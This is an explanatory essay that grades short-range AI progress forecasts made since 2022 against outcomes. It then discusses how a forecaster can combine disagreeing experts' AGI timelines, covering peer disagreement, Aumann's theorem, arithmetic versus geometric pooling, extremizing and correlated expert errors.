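Most short-range AI forecasts that have resolved since 2022 predicted slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters were further off than AI experts, and people who already expected AGI soon seem to have come closest. This is some reason to take short timelines more seriously, but a weaker one than the number of misses makes it appear.

### The Persuasion Tournament's AI questions

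By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute published the results that September in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Three of the AI questions were about standard tests for AI models, called benchmarks: MATH (problems from mathematics contests), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). Another was about a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

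| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The benchmark rows presumably show the probability forecasters gave to a score at least as high as the actual one. If so, a forecaster whose median was exactly right would have given 50%. Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters expected much slower progress.

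The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI but worse on climate technology. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, so their better AI scores may partly reflect a general habit of expecting a lot from one's own field. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public.

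The institute also found that the correlations between participants' short-range accuracy and their forecasts of risks over the next 75 years were all close to zero. However, 38 questions are too few to rule out a weak link.

Superforecasters had also underestimated AI progress in an earlier experiment. In 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of four benchmarks, including MATH and MMLU, from the forecasting company Hypermind. He recalls in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that the first year's results fell in the far right tail of the forecasters' distributions. Steinhardt had underestimated progress too, so he registered his own forecasts for the following year. According to Sarma and colleagues, he and the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated, and Hypermind's superforecasters underestimated progress the most. Machine learning researchers' forecasts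 had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters' were still too low.

### Forecasts for the end of 2025

A group with much shorter timelines did better. Between November 2024 and January 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 people, recruited mostly through its newsletter and posts on X, to forecast the year ahead. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what happened.

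| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
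| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Two of the benchmark forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. The FrontierMath forecast benefited from OpenAI announcing its o3 model, which scored 24%, while the survey was open. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) points out that this score already exceeded the median end-of-2025 forecast among people who answered before the announcement. The final median of 40% therefore includes answers from people who had just seen a very large jump in the score.

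The revenue forecast was the least accurate of the financial and technical forecasts. Many respondents assumed that annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) would double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold from the end of 2024. The respondents expected more from AI than almost anyone else, yet they predicted only about half the revenue that the companies reached.

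### Todd's comparison

The writer Benjamin Todd, a member of the LEAP panel, extended the scoring to October 2026. In March 2025 he had argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing the companies' hype. He now thinks he underestimated the pace of AI progress.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
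| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems) | Median LEAP expert: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030. Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | LEAP experts: 3.4 hours. Superforecasters: 3.5. Public: 3. Todd: 6 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
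| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company in September 2026 | *AI 2027*: $38 billion | About $65 billion |

The organisations that ran the surveys and tests confirm the main results. Epoch AI's figure for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 is 40.7%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that models surpassed the LiveCodeBench Pro forecasts soon after its survey closed. The time horizon forecasts were out of date even sooner. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest measured 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before it closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That one result covered most of the growth that the institute's experts expected by the end of December.

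Todd's list makes forecasters look more prone to underestimating AI progress than they were, because he drew it up before the forecasts' deadlines. In October 2026, a forecast for the end of 2026 or 2030 could already have proved too slow, but not yet too fast. The median expert's forecast of 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030 was exceeded within months, whereas a forecast of 100% by 2027 would not yet have been wrong. Old forecasts of AGI dates have the opposite problem, because they can only prove too early until AGI arrives. Todd says his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies at the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high. AI Digest's survey avoids the bias in Todd's list because all its questions had the same deadline.

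The scenario *AI 2027* erred in the other direction. Its authors grade it by estimating how fast events have moved compared with the scenario. For example, the scenario had the leading company's value rising from $300 billion in April 2025 to $500 billion in June, but OpenAI did not reach $500 billion until October. Two months of the scenario took six months, so on that measure progress went at about a third of the predicted pace. Revenue, however, was slightly ahead of the scenario at the end of 2025.

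In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75%, and taking their median would have given 84%. By August, Lifland and colleagues estimated 70–90%. Some of this rise may have come from dropping several older predictions, including a benchmark forecast that was much too high. They also noted that China had not merged its AI companies' projects, which the scenario had predicted would happen by mid-2026. At 75% of the predicted pace, events would have been about four months behind the scenario in August 2026, sixteen months after its publication. Todd counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts he looked at.

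### The mathematics miss

The largest error was about mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would solve a major open problem in the field, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Todd reports that the median answer was about 2054. The 2023 survey had implied 2050, so a year of rapid progress had not brought the predicted date any closer. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) recounts that on 8 September 2026, 21 months after the later survey, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow.

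A median of 2054 does not rule out 2026. Suppose a researcher thought the chance was the same every year and would add up to 50% after 30 years. The chance within 1.75 years would then be 1 − 0.5^(1.75/30), or about 4%. Things with a 4% chance do happen, but other forecasters had also put the solution much later. In 2025 the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040, according to Murphy and colleagues. Todd himself gave 7% by the end of 2027. In June 2026, three months before the solution, the median date on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was December 2035. (Only 17 people had answered that question, and it also requires publication in a journal, which would add some delay.)

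Many people who followed AI in mathematics closely were also surprised. In August 2025, *The Mathematician's Assistant* described the resolution of major conjectures by AI as "a distant prospect". According to Todd, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few people who predicted it, in July 2025. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

Results in mathematics suggested that progress was fast. In 2024 an AI system came one point short of an Olympiad gold medal, as *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) notes, but people had to translate the problems into computer code, and some solutions took days. A year later, several systems reached the gold standard, and about half of them worked entirely in ordinary language. In May 2026 an AI disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim about points in a plane. One mathematician quoted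 in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) would have recommended the proof to a top journal "without any hesitation", and was betting that AI mathematics would not plateau soon. Someone who updated on each of these results would have forecast a date far earlier than 2054 by the summer of 2026.

Todd thinks he underestimated how quickly models would master FrontierMath and overestimated the gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea. There is still a gap. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that the best models solve about 90% of FrontierMath's hardest tier, but that only ten of 49 open problems on a companion list had been solved by autumn 2026. AI solved five of the ten alone, and people working with AI solved the other five, including one of the three problems whose solution would count as a breakthrough.

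### Company leaders and the wider economy

The heads of AI companies were the main group to err on the fast side. The website AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven prominent predictions, five of which had come due by September 2026. Three of those came from company leaders, and the site counts all three as misses:

- Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
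- Sam Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.
- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected AI to be writing 90% of code by 2025.

The only correct forecast was Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Google DeepMind's system won gold with 35 points out of 42.

Three predictions are too few to establish a track record, especially since the site picks the "loudest" ones. Altman's prediction is also hard to grade. *AI 2027* described the coding agents of 2025 as working more like employees, and Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that passage fairly accurate, although they were grading their own work. Todd judges the company leaders less harshly. His rule of thumb is that whatever they said would happen in six months took six to eighteen months. That would make them less wrong than the superforecasters, but a rule based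 on such short-term predictions may not work for the next decade.

Grades for longer AI forecasts are mostly provisional. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) assesses a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three of the essay's main predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade, and one, that openly available models would fade, as wrong.

Forecasts of little economic change did well. In March 2025 Todd wrote that most of the economy would probably "continue pretty much as normal for a while". Most forecasters agreed, and in October 2026 he still saw no large effect on GDP or employment. This supports the view that AI will spread slowly, but it is only weak evidence against short timelines, because many people with short timelines had made the same forecast. Use of AI at work was a little higher than expected. Most LEAP forecasts were that AI would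 assist with about 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%.

Epoch AI quotes Dwarkesh Patel's observation that models were becoming more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predicted, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predicted. This fits much of the record, but revenue is an exception. Customers were paying for AI at a rate that almost nobody had forecast, which is hard to explain if it was not useful to them, even if the benefit was too small or too recent to show up in GDP.

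### Many misses, one cause

All four AI surprises in the Persuasion Tournament happened because large language models improved faster than people expected. Whether they count as four pieces of evidence or one makes a big difference.

If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would put the chance of all four happening at 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023, or about 1 in 32,000. The experts' probabilities would put it at about 1 in 500, so the results would favour the experts' view of AI by roughly 65 to 1. At the other extreme, if the speed of progress in language models alone decided all four outcomes, any world with Olympiad gold would also have the three high benchmark scores. The chance of all four would then equal the chance of the least likely one, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. That would favour the experts' view by less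 than 4 to 1.

The true number is probably closer to 4 than to 65. In AI Digest's survey, people who gave a high forecast on one question tended to give high forecasts on most of the others. Epoch AI also notes that scores on the survey's five benchmarks tend to rise together. The items on Todd's list are linked too, since better models raise scores on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, lengthen time horizons and bring in revenue.

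*A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) shows that even 100 independent questions are not enough to reliably identify the best forecaster. If 100 events each have a 50% chance of occurring, someone who says 50% every time is a perfect forecaster, and someone who says 55% every time is slightly biased. But the biased forecaster gets the better Brier score whenever 53 or more of the events occur, which happens by luck about 31% of the time.

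When the outcomes of the questions share a cause, luck matters more, because everyone who leans towards fast progress does well in a fast year. The top places for 2025 and 2026 would therefore have gone to forecasters who lean that way, whether or not they could have foreseen a slow year. On the climate questions, where a technology fell short of expectations, optimists scored badly.

### Base rates, or the wrong base rates?

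Superforecasters usually start from base rates, but the tournament's other results make it doubtful that their poor AI scores show a failure of the outside view. The Forecasting Research Institute also scored two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. Individual forecasters, expert or not, failed to beat either rule. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend rule either. This was partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, so the result does not show that the trend rule would have got the AI questions right. But it also gives no support to the idea that people did badly because they relied too much on past trends.

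The time horizon forecasts suggest a different mistake. About 8.4 months remained in 2026 when the LEAP survey opened, and the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. Extending it at METR's original doubling time of about seven months, and at the roughly four months seen since 2024, gives:

| Doubling time | Calculation | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.5 × 2^(8.4/7) | 3.4 hours |
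| 4 months | 1.5 × 2^(8.4/4) | 6.4 hours |

The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5, and Todd 6. The panel's medians closely matched what the slower, older trend implied. Nobody knows how many panellists extrapolated from that trend, and the match may be a coincidence, but their outside view appears to have been based on the wrong period.

Todd says he could not tell in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last or revert to the average, so he often forecast something halfway between. This fits the rule that a trend that has lasted for time T has a T/(T + x) chance of lasting another x. In March 2025 the faster trend was about 14 months old and had to last 22 more to reach the end of 2026, which gives it a 39% chance. By April 2026 it was about 28 months old and had to last only eight more, which gives 78%. A halfway forecast was therefore reasonable in March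 2025, but by April 2026 a forecast that matched the slow trend was much harder to defend.

Todd's other mistake was to extend benchmark scores in a straight line. He now thinks that going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. Scores near the top of the scale have to level off, so a common approach is to extend the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the score. FrontierMath scores rose from 2% to 40.7% in the 13 months to the end of 2025. Extending that trend for nine more months gives about 67% in September 2026 if the rate is measured in percentage points, and about 89% if it is measured in log-odds. The actual score was 94%. Forecasts based on the shape of the curve can also be wrong. Some of AI Digest's respondents expected SWE-bench Verified scores to rise quickly because scores had reached the steep part of the curve, and that was the only benchmark where the median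 forecast was too high.

Olympiad gold was a harder case for the outside view because it had never happened, so there was no series to extend. Giving low probabilities to dramatic firsts is usually wise, and it must have helped the superforecasters score well on the tournament's many unlikely events that did not occur. The same habit would also explain their 2.3% forecast for Olympiad gold. But they had some warning about AI. Participants made their forecasts between June and October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, and Steinhardt reported the first large misses on MATH at around the same time. The superforecasters could also have used AI forecasters' past errors as a base rate, but few seem to have done so.

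### From benchmarks to AGI dates

Someone can predict benchmark scores well and still be decades off about AGI. Epoch AI found that respondents to AI Digest's survey who expected HLMI by 2030 were no more accurate than the rest. If anything, people with longer timelines did slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland with Ege Erdil, whose timelines are long mainly because he thinks benchmarks are weaker evidence of progress towards HLMI, rather than because he expects scores to rise slowly. Fast benchmark progress counts against a long timeline that depended on slow progress, but not against one held for Erdil's reason.

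AI abilities have also not arrived in the order people expected. In 2023, AI researchers expected HLMI to arrive about three years before AI solved a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems, although HLMI would have to be able to solve such problems too. They evidently thought famous open problems would be among the last things AI solved. AI has now solved one, and HLMI has not arrived. The mathematics forecast was wrong by 28 years, which is a reason to move the HLMI forecast earlier, but by much less than that, because the remaining obstacles may lie in quite different kinds of work.

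Nearly all the resolved forecasts also looked no more than three years ahead, during a period without a long slowdown. They can show who recognised that AI was speeding up, but not who would recognise a coming stall, which could matter more over several decades. Sarma and colleagues want frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with separate scores for researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. These would produce more data quickly, but still only on short-range forecasts.

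The Persuasion Tournament's next questions resolve in 2030, eight years after the forecasts. One is whether Bostrom will have agreed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance, and domain experts gave it 9%.

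## How a forecaster should combine experts who disagree

Suppose that two well-informed researchers, Carla and Omar, give these chances that AGI will have arrived:

| | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2045 | By 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Omar | 4% | 10% | 28% | 50% |

Two experts might give median dates of 2030 and 2060 for transformative AI, and barely change them after reading the same papers and arguing for months. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also changed their forecasts little after months of debate. Each expert has to decide whether the other's opinion is a reason to change their own, and a forecaster who consults both has to combine their forecasts into one.

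### Disagreement between peers

Philosophers call two people epistemic peers on a question if they have equally good evidence and are equally good at assessing it. In David Christensen's example, two friends at a restaurant each work out in their heads each person's share of the bill, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. They have done this for years and have been right equally often. Christensen argued in 2007 that each should now be about as confident in the friend's answer as in their own.

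Adam Elga defended the same idea that year and called it the "equal weight view". Before doing the sum, each friend would have said that if they disagreed, they were equally likely to be right. Elga holds that they should still say so afterwards, unless they learn something relevant, such as that one of them was drunk. Otherwise a person could come to believe that they were the better judge just by siding with themselves in repeated disagreements.

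The simplest way to apply this is for Carla and Omar both to move to 35% for 2035, halfway between their forecasts. But the friends know they are peers because they have checked many bills, and nobody has a track record of predicting AGI correctly. Elga also thought that his view requires less compromise in messier disputes. Two people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many connected questions, so each already thinks the other has poor judgment in that area and isn't a peer. Carla and Omar probably disagree about what benchmarks measure, whether automated research would keep accelerating, and how much economic history matters. If so, Elga's view may let both of them stay roughly where they are. Christensen is stricter and requires any reason for discounting a peer to be independent of the reasoning in dispute. Carla could discount Omar's forecast because he had not looked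 at any results since 2024, but not because she finds 2060 absurd.

Thomas Kelly objects that the equal weight view ignores what the evidence supports. If the evidence supports 10%, Omar has read it correctly and Carla has not, yet under the equal weight view both should say 35%. On Kelly's "total evidence view", a reasonable forecast depends on both the original evidence and what peers make of it, so Carla should move further than Omar. The difficulty is that each of them thinks they read it correctly. Still, Kelly's view gives a forecaster a reason to check the arguments. Someone who had found the mistakes in the AI Futures Project's 2025 model could reasonably have given its dates less weight. Kelly also accepts that when many people reach the same opinion independently, their agreement can outweigh one person's reading of the evidence.

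People sometimes cite a 1976 theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann to show that rational people cannot disagree. Aumann proved that two people must give an event the same probability if they start from the same prior probabilities, update them by Bayes's rule, and have common knowledge of each other's current probabilities (each knows the other's number, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on). *Epistemic modesty* (2017), an essay on responding to disagreement, starts from a similarly ideal case, in which the other person is equally intelligent, rational and well informed, and shares one's prior.

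The theorem does not imply that people should average their estimates. Suppose two people both start at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and each finds separate evidence that multiplies the odds by six, which brings them to 6 to 9, or 40%. When they exchange estimates, each learns that the other has found evidence as strong as their own, so both multiply their odds by six again and move to 36 to 9, or 80%.

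Carla and Omar do not meet Aumann's conditions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, differences in starting points explained much more of the disagreement about AI risk than differences in near-term expectations did. If the same is true of timelines, two careful people can share all their evidence and still disagree. Their disagreement shows only that at least one of Aumann's conditions fails. The failed condition may be the shared prior, in which case both people may have reasoned well.

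### The case for deferring, and against it

In 2017 Gregory Lewis, a researcher on biological risks, argued for a strong form of deference, in which a person gives their own opinion no more weight than that of any one peer. He imagines an outsider who knows only that Adam is 80% sure a tree is an oak, that Beatrice is 40% sure, and that they are equally good judges. Over thousands of such trees, the outsider would do best by averaging the two estimates, which gives 60% here. Lewis thinks Adam should do the same. Adam knows why he believes the tree is an oak, but his 80% already reflects those reasons, so favouring his own number would count them twice.

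Deference can cause double counting too. Suppose three forecasters privately put the chance of AGI by 2035 at 60%, 10% and 10%, an average of 27%. If the two sceptics each average their own view with the 60% and report 35%, the average of the three reports is 43%. Lewis therefore recommends sharing an estimate based on one's own reading of the evidence, and acting on a separate estimate that takes everyone's views into account. Few forecasters who publish timelines say which of the two they are giving.

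Nick Beckstead's 2013 version leaves more room for unusual views. He recommends believing what a broad group of trustworthy people would believe if they had our evidence and were trying to be accurate. He would have us choose them by signs of trustworthiness that many people accept, because the people who impress us personally often share our blind spots. Someone who holds an unusual view can test it by trying to convince such people. On this approach, Carla may keep her short timeline if she has good reason to think that sensible outsiders would adopt it after studying what she has studied, but that is hard to predict. When Open Philanthropy sent Davidson's report on explosive growth to outside reviewers, two of the three academic economists strongly disagreed with it, while the two reviewers from outside academic economics found little to dispute.

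Eliezer Yudkowsky argued against this kind of modesty in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*. He thinks people should use everything they know about how reliable they and others are, instead of assuming they are average for a broad category such as "people who think they reason well". He also points out that ideal reasoners of Aumann's kind agree because each follows the evidence, including the other's opinion, and not because they aim to agree. Nobody defers to everyone, either. Most people believe in God, so a modest atheist must already have used their own judgment to decide whose opinions to count.

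Yudkowsky instead suggests asking whether the experts have an incentive to get the answer right. A large company's share price is hard to beat because anyone who spots a mistake in it can make money by correcting it. But officials at the Bank of Japan would not have gained personally from a better policy, so Yudkowsky did not think it arrogant to agree with some economics bloggers who thought the bank was creating too little money.

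This test is easy to abuse. *Living in an Inadequate World*, a chapter of the same book, warns careless readers that they "will detect inadequacy every time" they look for it. The test also gives little help with timelines, because hardly anyone has a strong incentive to get them right. AI researchers face workplace pressures that have little to do with accuracy, and no prize will pay out on a 2060 forecast for decades. These are reasons to trust the experts less, but someone forecasting alone gets no better feedback. Lewis asks people who dismiss experts why they themselves would do any better, and that is a good question here.

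### Who counts as an expert

Both sides of the argument about modesty assume that a forecaster can tell who the experts are. Lewis gives a case where this would have been hard. Someone in the early 1940s wants to know whether a bomb could be thousands of times more powerful than any existing one. Specialists in explosives would probably have said no, and the physicists of the Manhattan Project would have said yes. The question sounds like one for explosives specialists, and a forecaster would need to know some physics to see that it was one for physicists.

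AGI timelines may be a harder case, because they may not fall within any group's expertise. In *AI Timelines* (2021), Karnofsky argued that no established field studies the question. Answering it takes some knowledge of AI, neuroscience, economics, history and probability, and no job or degree covers them all. He compared relying only on AI researchers to asking solar panel developers or oil companies to forecast climate change. Both groups know part of the subject, but building a technology is a different skill from forecasting it. He also doubted that the work suits a university department, since it is more like predicting who will win an election than like political science.

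Karnofsky did not think people should wait for a field to develop, because a consensus might come too late to be useful and critics are more likely to find the flaws in an idea once others take it seriously. He forecast a more than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and about a 50% chance by 2060. He was not a neutral judge, since he then helped run Open Philanthropy, which had produced most of the reports he relied on. Something closer to a field has since developed, with METR measuring AI abilities and the Forecasting Research Institute running a standing panel. But the field is still small, and many of the people in it know one another.

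Experts in a small field that formed around a concern may also agree partly because people who already shared that concern were more likely to join. *Ingroup deference*, an essay on how far members of a community should defer to its shared opinions, suggests that if the community's beliefs on a question were unusual from the start, members should instead move towards what people outside it think. For example, selection probably explains part of the agreement among the AI safety leaders whose median for AGI was 2033. How much to discount their agreement depends on how many of them changed their minds after joining, which their survey does not show.

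A forecaster can consult AI researchers, who rarely study forecasting; superforecasters, who underestimated recent AI progress; economists, who mostly study adoption; and specialists selected for their concern about AI. These groups have different weaknesses, which is a better reason to consult several of them than a belief that one has the right training.

### Two ways to average probabilities

Once a forecaster has decided whom to count, the simplest way to pool Carla's 60% for 2035 with Omar's 10% is to take the arithmetic mean, which is 35%. The main alternative is to average the odds. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), where p is its probability, so 10% is 1/9 and 60% is 3/2. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product:

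√(1/9 × 3/2) ≈ 0.41

Odds of 0.41 correspond to a probability of 0.41/1.41, or 29%. (For n experts, multiply all the odds together and take the nth root.)

The arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds differ more when one expert gives an extreme answer. Adamczewski compares two experts who say 1% and 10% with two who say 0.1% and 10%. The arithmetic mean hardly changes, from 5.5% to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds drops from 3.2% to 1.0%. That drop is justified if the expert who said 0.1% has good evidence rather than being overconfident.

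Both methods have flaws. Suppose Carla and Omar see a new result that they agree is twice as likely if AGI arrives by 2035 as if it does not. Each doubles their odds, which puts Carla at 75% and Omar at 18%. The geometric mean of their new odds corresponds to 45%, and pooling first and then doubling the odds gives the same answer. With the arithmetic mean of their probabilities, the order matters. Updating first gives 47%, and averaging first gives 52%.

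The geometric mean depends on how the forecaster divides up the future. Suppose a forecaster applies it separately to four periods (up to 2030, 2031–2035, 2036–2060 and later) and rescales the results to add up to 100%. The chance of AGI by 2035 is then 27% instead of 29%, even though the experts' forecasts are the same. The arithmetic mean gives 35% either way.

Whether to use the arithmetic or geometric mean of the experts' probabilities depends on why they disagree. If one expert says 60%, another says 10%, and exactly one of them has the right picture of the world but nobody knows which, each number has a half chance of being right, and the arithmetic mean gives 35%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers a similar case, in which someone hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and does not know which to trust. If both experts have instead weighed all the arguments, including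 each other's, and their numbers are noisy estimates based on the same evidence, the case for the geometric mean is stronger. Disagreements about timelines look more like the first situation. Kokotajlo and Erdil, for example, differ mainly over whether AI research would keep accelerating after AI companies automate it, and a compromise number can hide that one of them is probably badly wrong.

The choice of average can also affect decisions. Suppose a precaution costs $10 and is worth $500 if AGI arrives by 2030, and two experts put the chance of that at 10% and 0.1%. The precaution's expected value is about $25 using the arithmetic mean of their estimates and about $5 using the geometric mean, so it is worth buying only under the arithmetic mean. Someone who wants to be safe if either expert turns out to be right will prefer the arithmetic mean.

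On about 850 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, the geometric mean of odds had an average Brier score of 0.116 and the arithmetic mean 0.122, where lower is better. Both gave more weight to recent forecasts. Without that weighting, the geometric mean scored 0.130, so choosing which forecasts to count most mattered more than choosing the formula. The same is probably true for AGI. Carla and Omar are 50 points apart on 2035, while the two methods differ by only six, so a forecaster who can find a good reason to trust Carla or Omar more should spend time on that rather than on choosing a formula.

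### Making the pooled forecast more extreme

Both averages always fall between the experts' own numbers. Yet the two people in the Aumann example each said 40%, and the right answer after they combined their evidence was 80%. Extremizing tries to correct for this by pushing the pooled forecast away from the middle. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, use the formula

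p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

where p is the pooled probability. This is the same as raising its odds to the power a. If a is 1, nothing changes, and if a is 2.5, 60% becomes 73%.

Baron and colleagues give two reasons for extremizing a pooled forecast, or moving it further from 50%. The first applies to the arithmetic mean. If the best possible estimate is 99%, a forecaster can be far too low but only slightly too high, so errors drag the average towards 50%. The median does not have this problem. The second reason applies to the median as well. Sensible forecasters know that they are missing information, so they say 60% when their own evidence alone might suggest 80%. If many of them say 60% for different reasons, someone who knew all those reasons could be much more confident. Baron and colleagues found that extremizing improved the accuracy of pooled forecasts of international events. In later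 work they also found groups whose forecasts needed to be less extreme, presumably because the members were overconfident.

This second reason largely disappears when forecasters all have the same information. Baron and colleagues point out that if everyone has all the available information, nobody needs to hold back and a should be 1. On the Metaculus questions, where forecasters could usually see the crowd's forecast, a power of 2.5 slightly improved the geometric mean's Brier score but worsened its score on a measure that penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. AGI forecasters also rely heavily on the same few sources, which is a reason to extremize little or not at all.

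Another difficulty is knowing which direction is more extreme. The formula pushes forecasts away from 50%, which makes sense only if the forecasters started from 50%. For a different starting point, the correction is

extremized odds = B × (M/B)^a

where M is the pooled odds and B is the odds that the forecasters would have given without their special evidence. Carla and Omar's geometric mean for 2035 is 29%. With a power of 1.5 and a starting point of 50%, it falls to 21%. If they started from a base rate of 5%, it rises to 53%. A forecaster who does not know where the experts started cannot say whether extremizing should make the chance of AGI by 2035 higher or lower.

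Using 50% as the starting point for every year also makes a timeline narrower, because it lowers the early probabilities and raises the late ones. That would remove much of the uncertainty that made several experts necessary.

### Averaging dates

People often average experts' dates instead of their probabilities. The medians of 2030 and 2060 average 2045, which looks reasonable, since the average of Carla's and Omar's probabilities also reaches 50% at about that time. But the early years come out very differently:

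| | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2045 | By 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of their probabilities | 27% | 35% | 49% | 65% |

Someone who hears only "2045" would not guess that there is a 27% chance of AGI by 2030. Averaging more of the dates doesn't help either. Suppose Carla's forecast reaches 10% in 2027 and Omar's reaches 10% in 2035. A curve built from averaged dates gives AGI only a 10% chance by 2031, even though Carla considers AGI by then more likely than not.

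Averaging probabilities keeps both views, so the combined forecast allows for AGI coming very soon or taking decades. Averaging dates produces a forecast in the middle that neither expert holds. Averaging dates would be right if Carla and Omar were measuring the same thing with errors in opposite directions, as two people might when guessing the height of a tower, but it is wrong if one of them is right about how AI develops.

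### Experts who share evidence

A survey of a thousand experts looks far more reliable than a conversation with three, but it may not be. Suppose each of J experts gives an estimate whose error has variance σ², and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of r. The variance of the average estimate's error is then

σ² × (1 + (J − 1)r) / J

If the errors were independent, the average of n experts would have a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts that the group is worth:

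n = J / (1 + (J − 1)r)

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed how low this number tends to be.

| Correlation between errors | 10 experts are worth | 1,000 experts are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

However many experts there are, their combined forecast is never worth more than 1/r independent opinions, where r is the correlation between their errors. This is because averaging removes the errors that differ from expert to expert but not the errors they share. With a correlation of 0.3, going from 10 experts to 1,000 adds less than one independent opinion. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) call this result surprising and try to make it intuitive in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*

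Nobody knows how correlated experts' errors in forecasting AGI are, because no errors have been observed yet, but evidence from other fields suggests the correlation could be high. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* reports an average correlation of 0.60 between 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine who forecast its advertising pages. Other studies found 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. These are correlations between forecasts rather than errors, and the errors may be less correlated, because good forecasters agree partly because they are right.

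Experts' judgments are similar partly because they had similar training and partly because they use the same information. In Broomell and Budescu's model, the strongest influence on this similarity is how closely the pieces of information agree with one another. Better AI models raise most indicators of AI progress at once, so forecasters who use different indicators may still be relying on much the same information.

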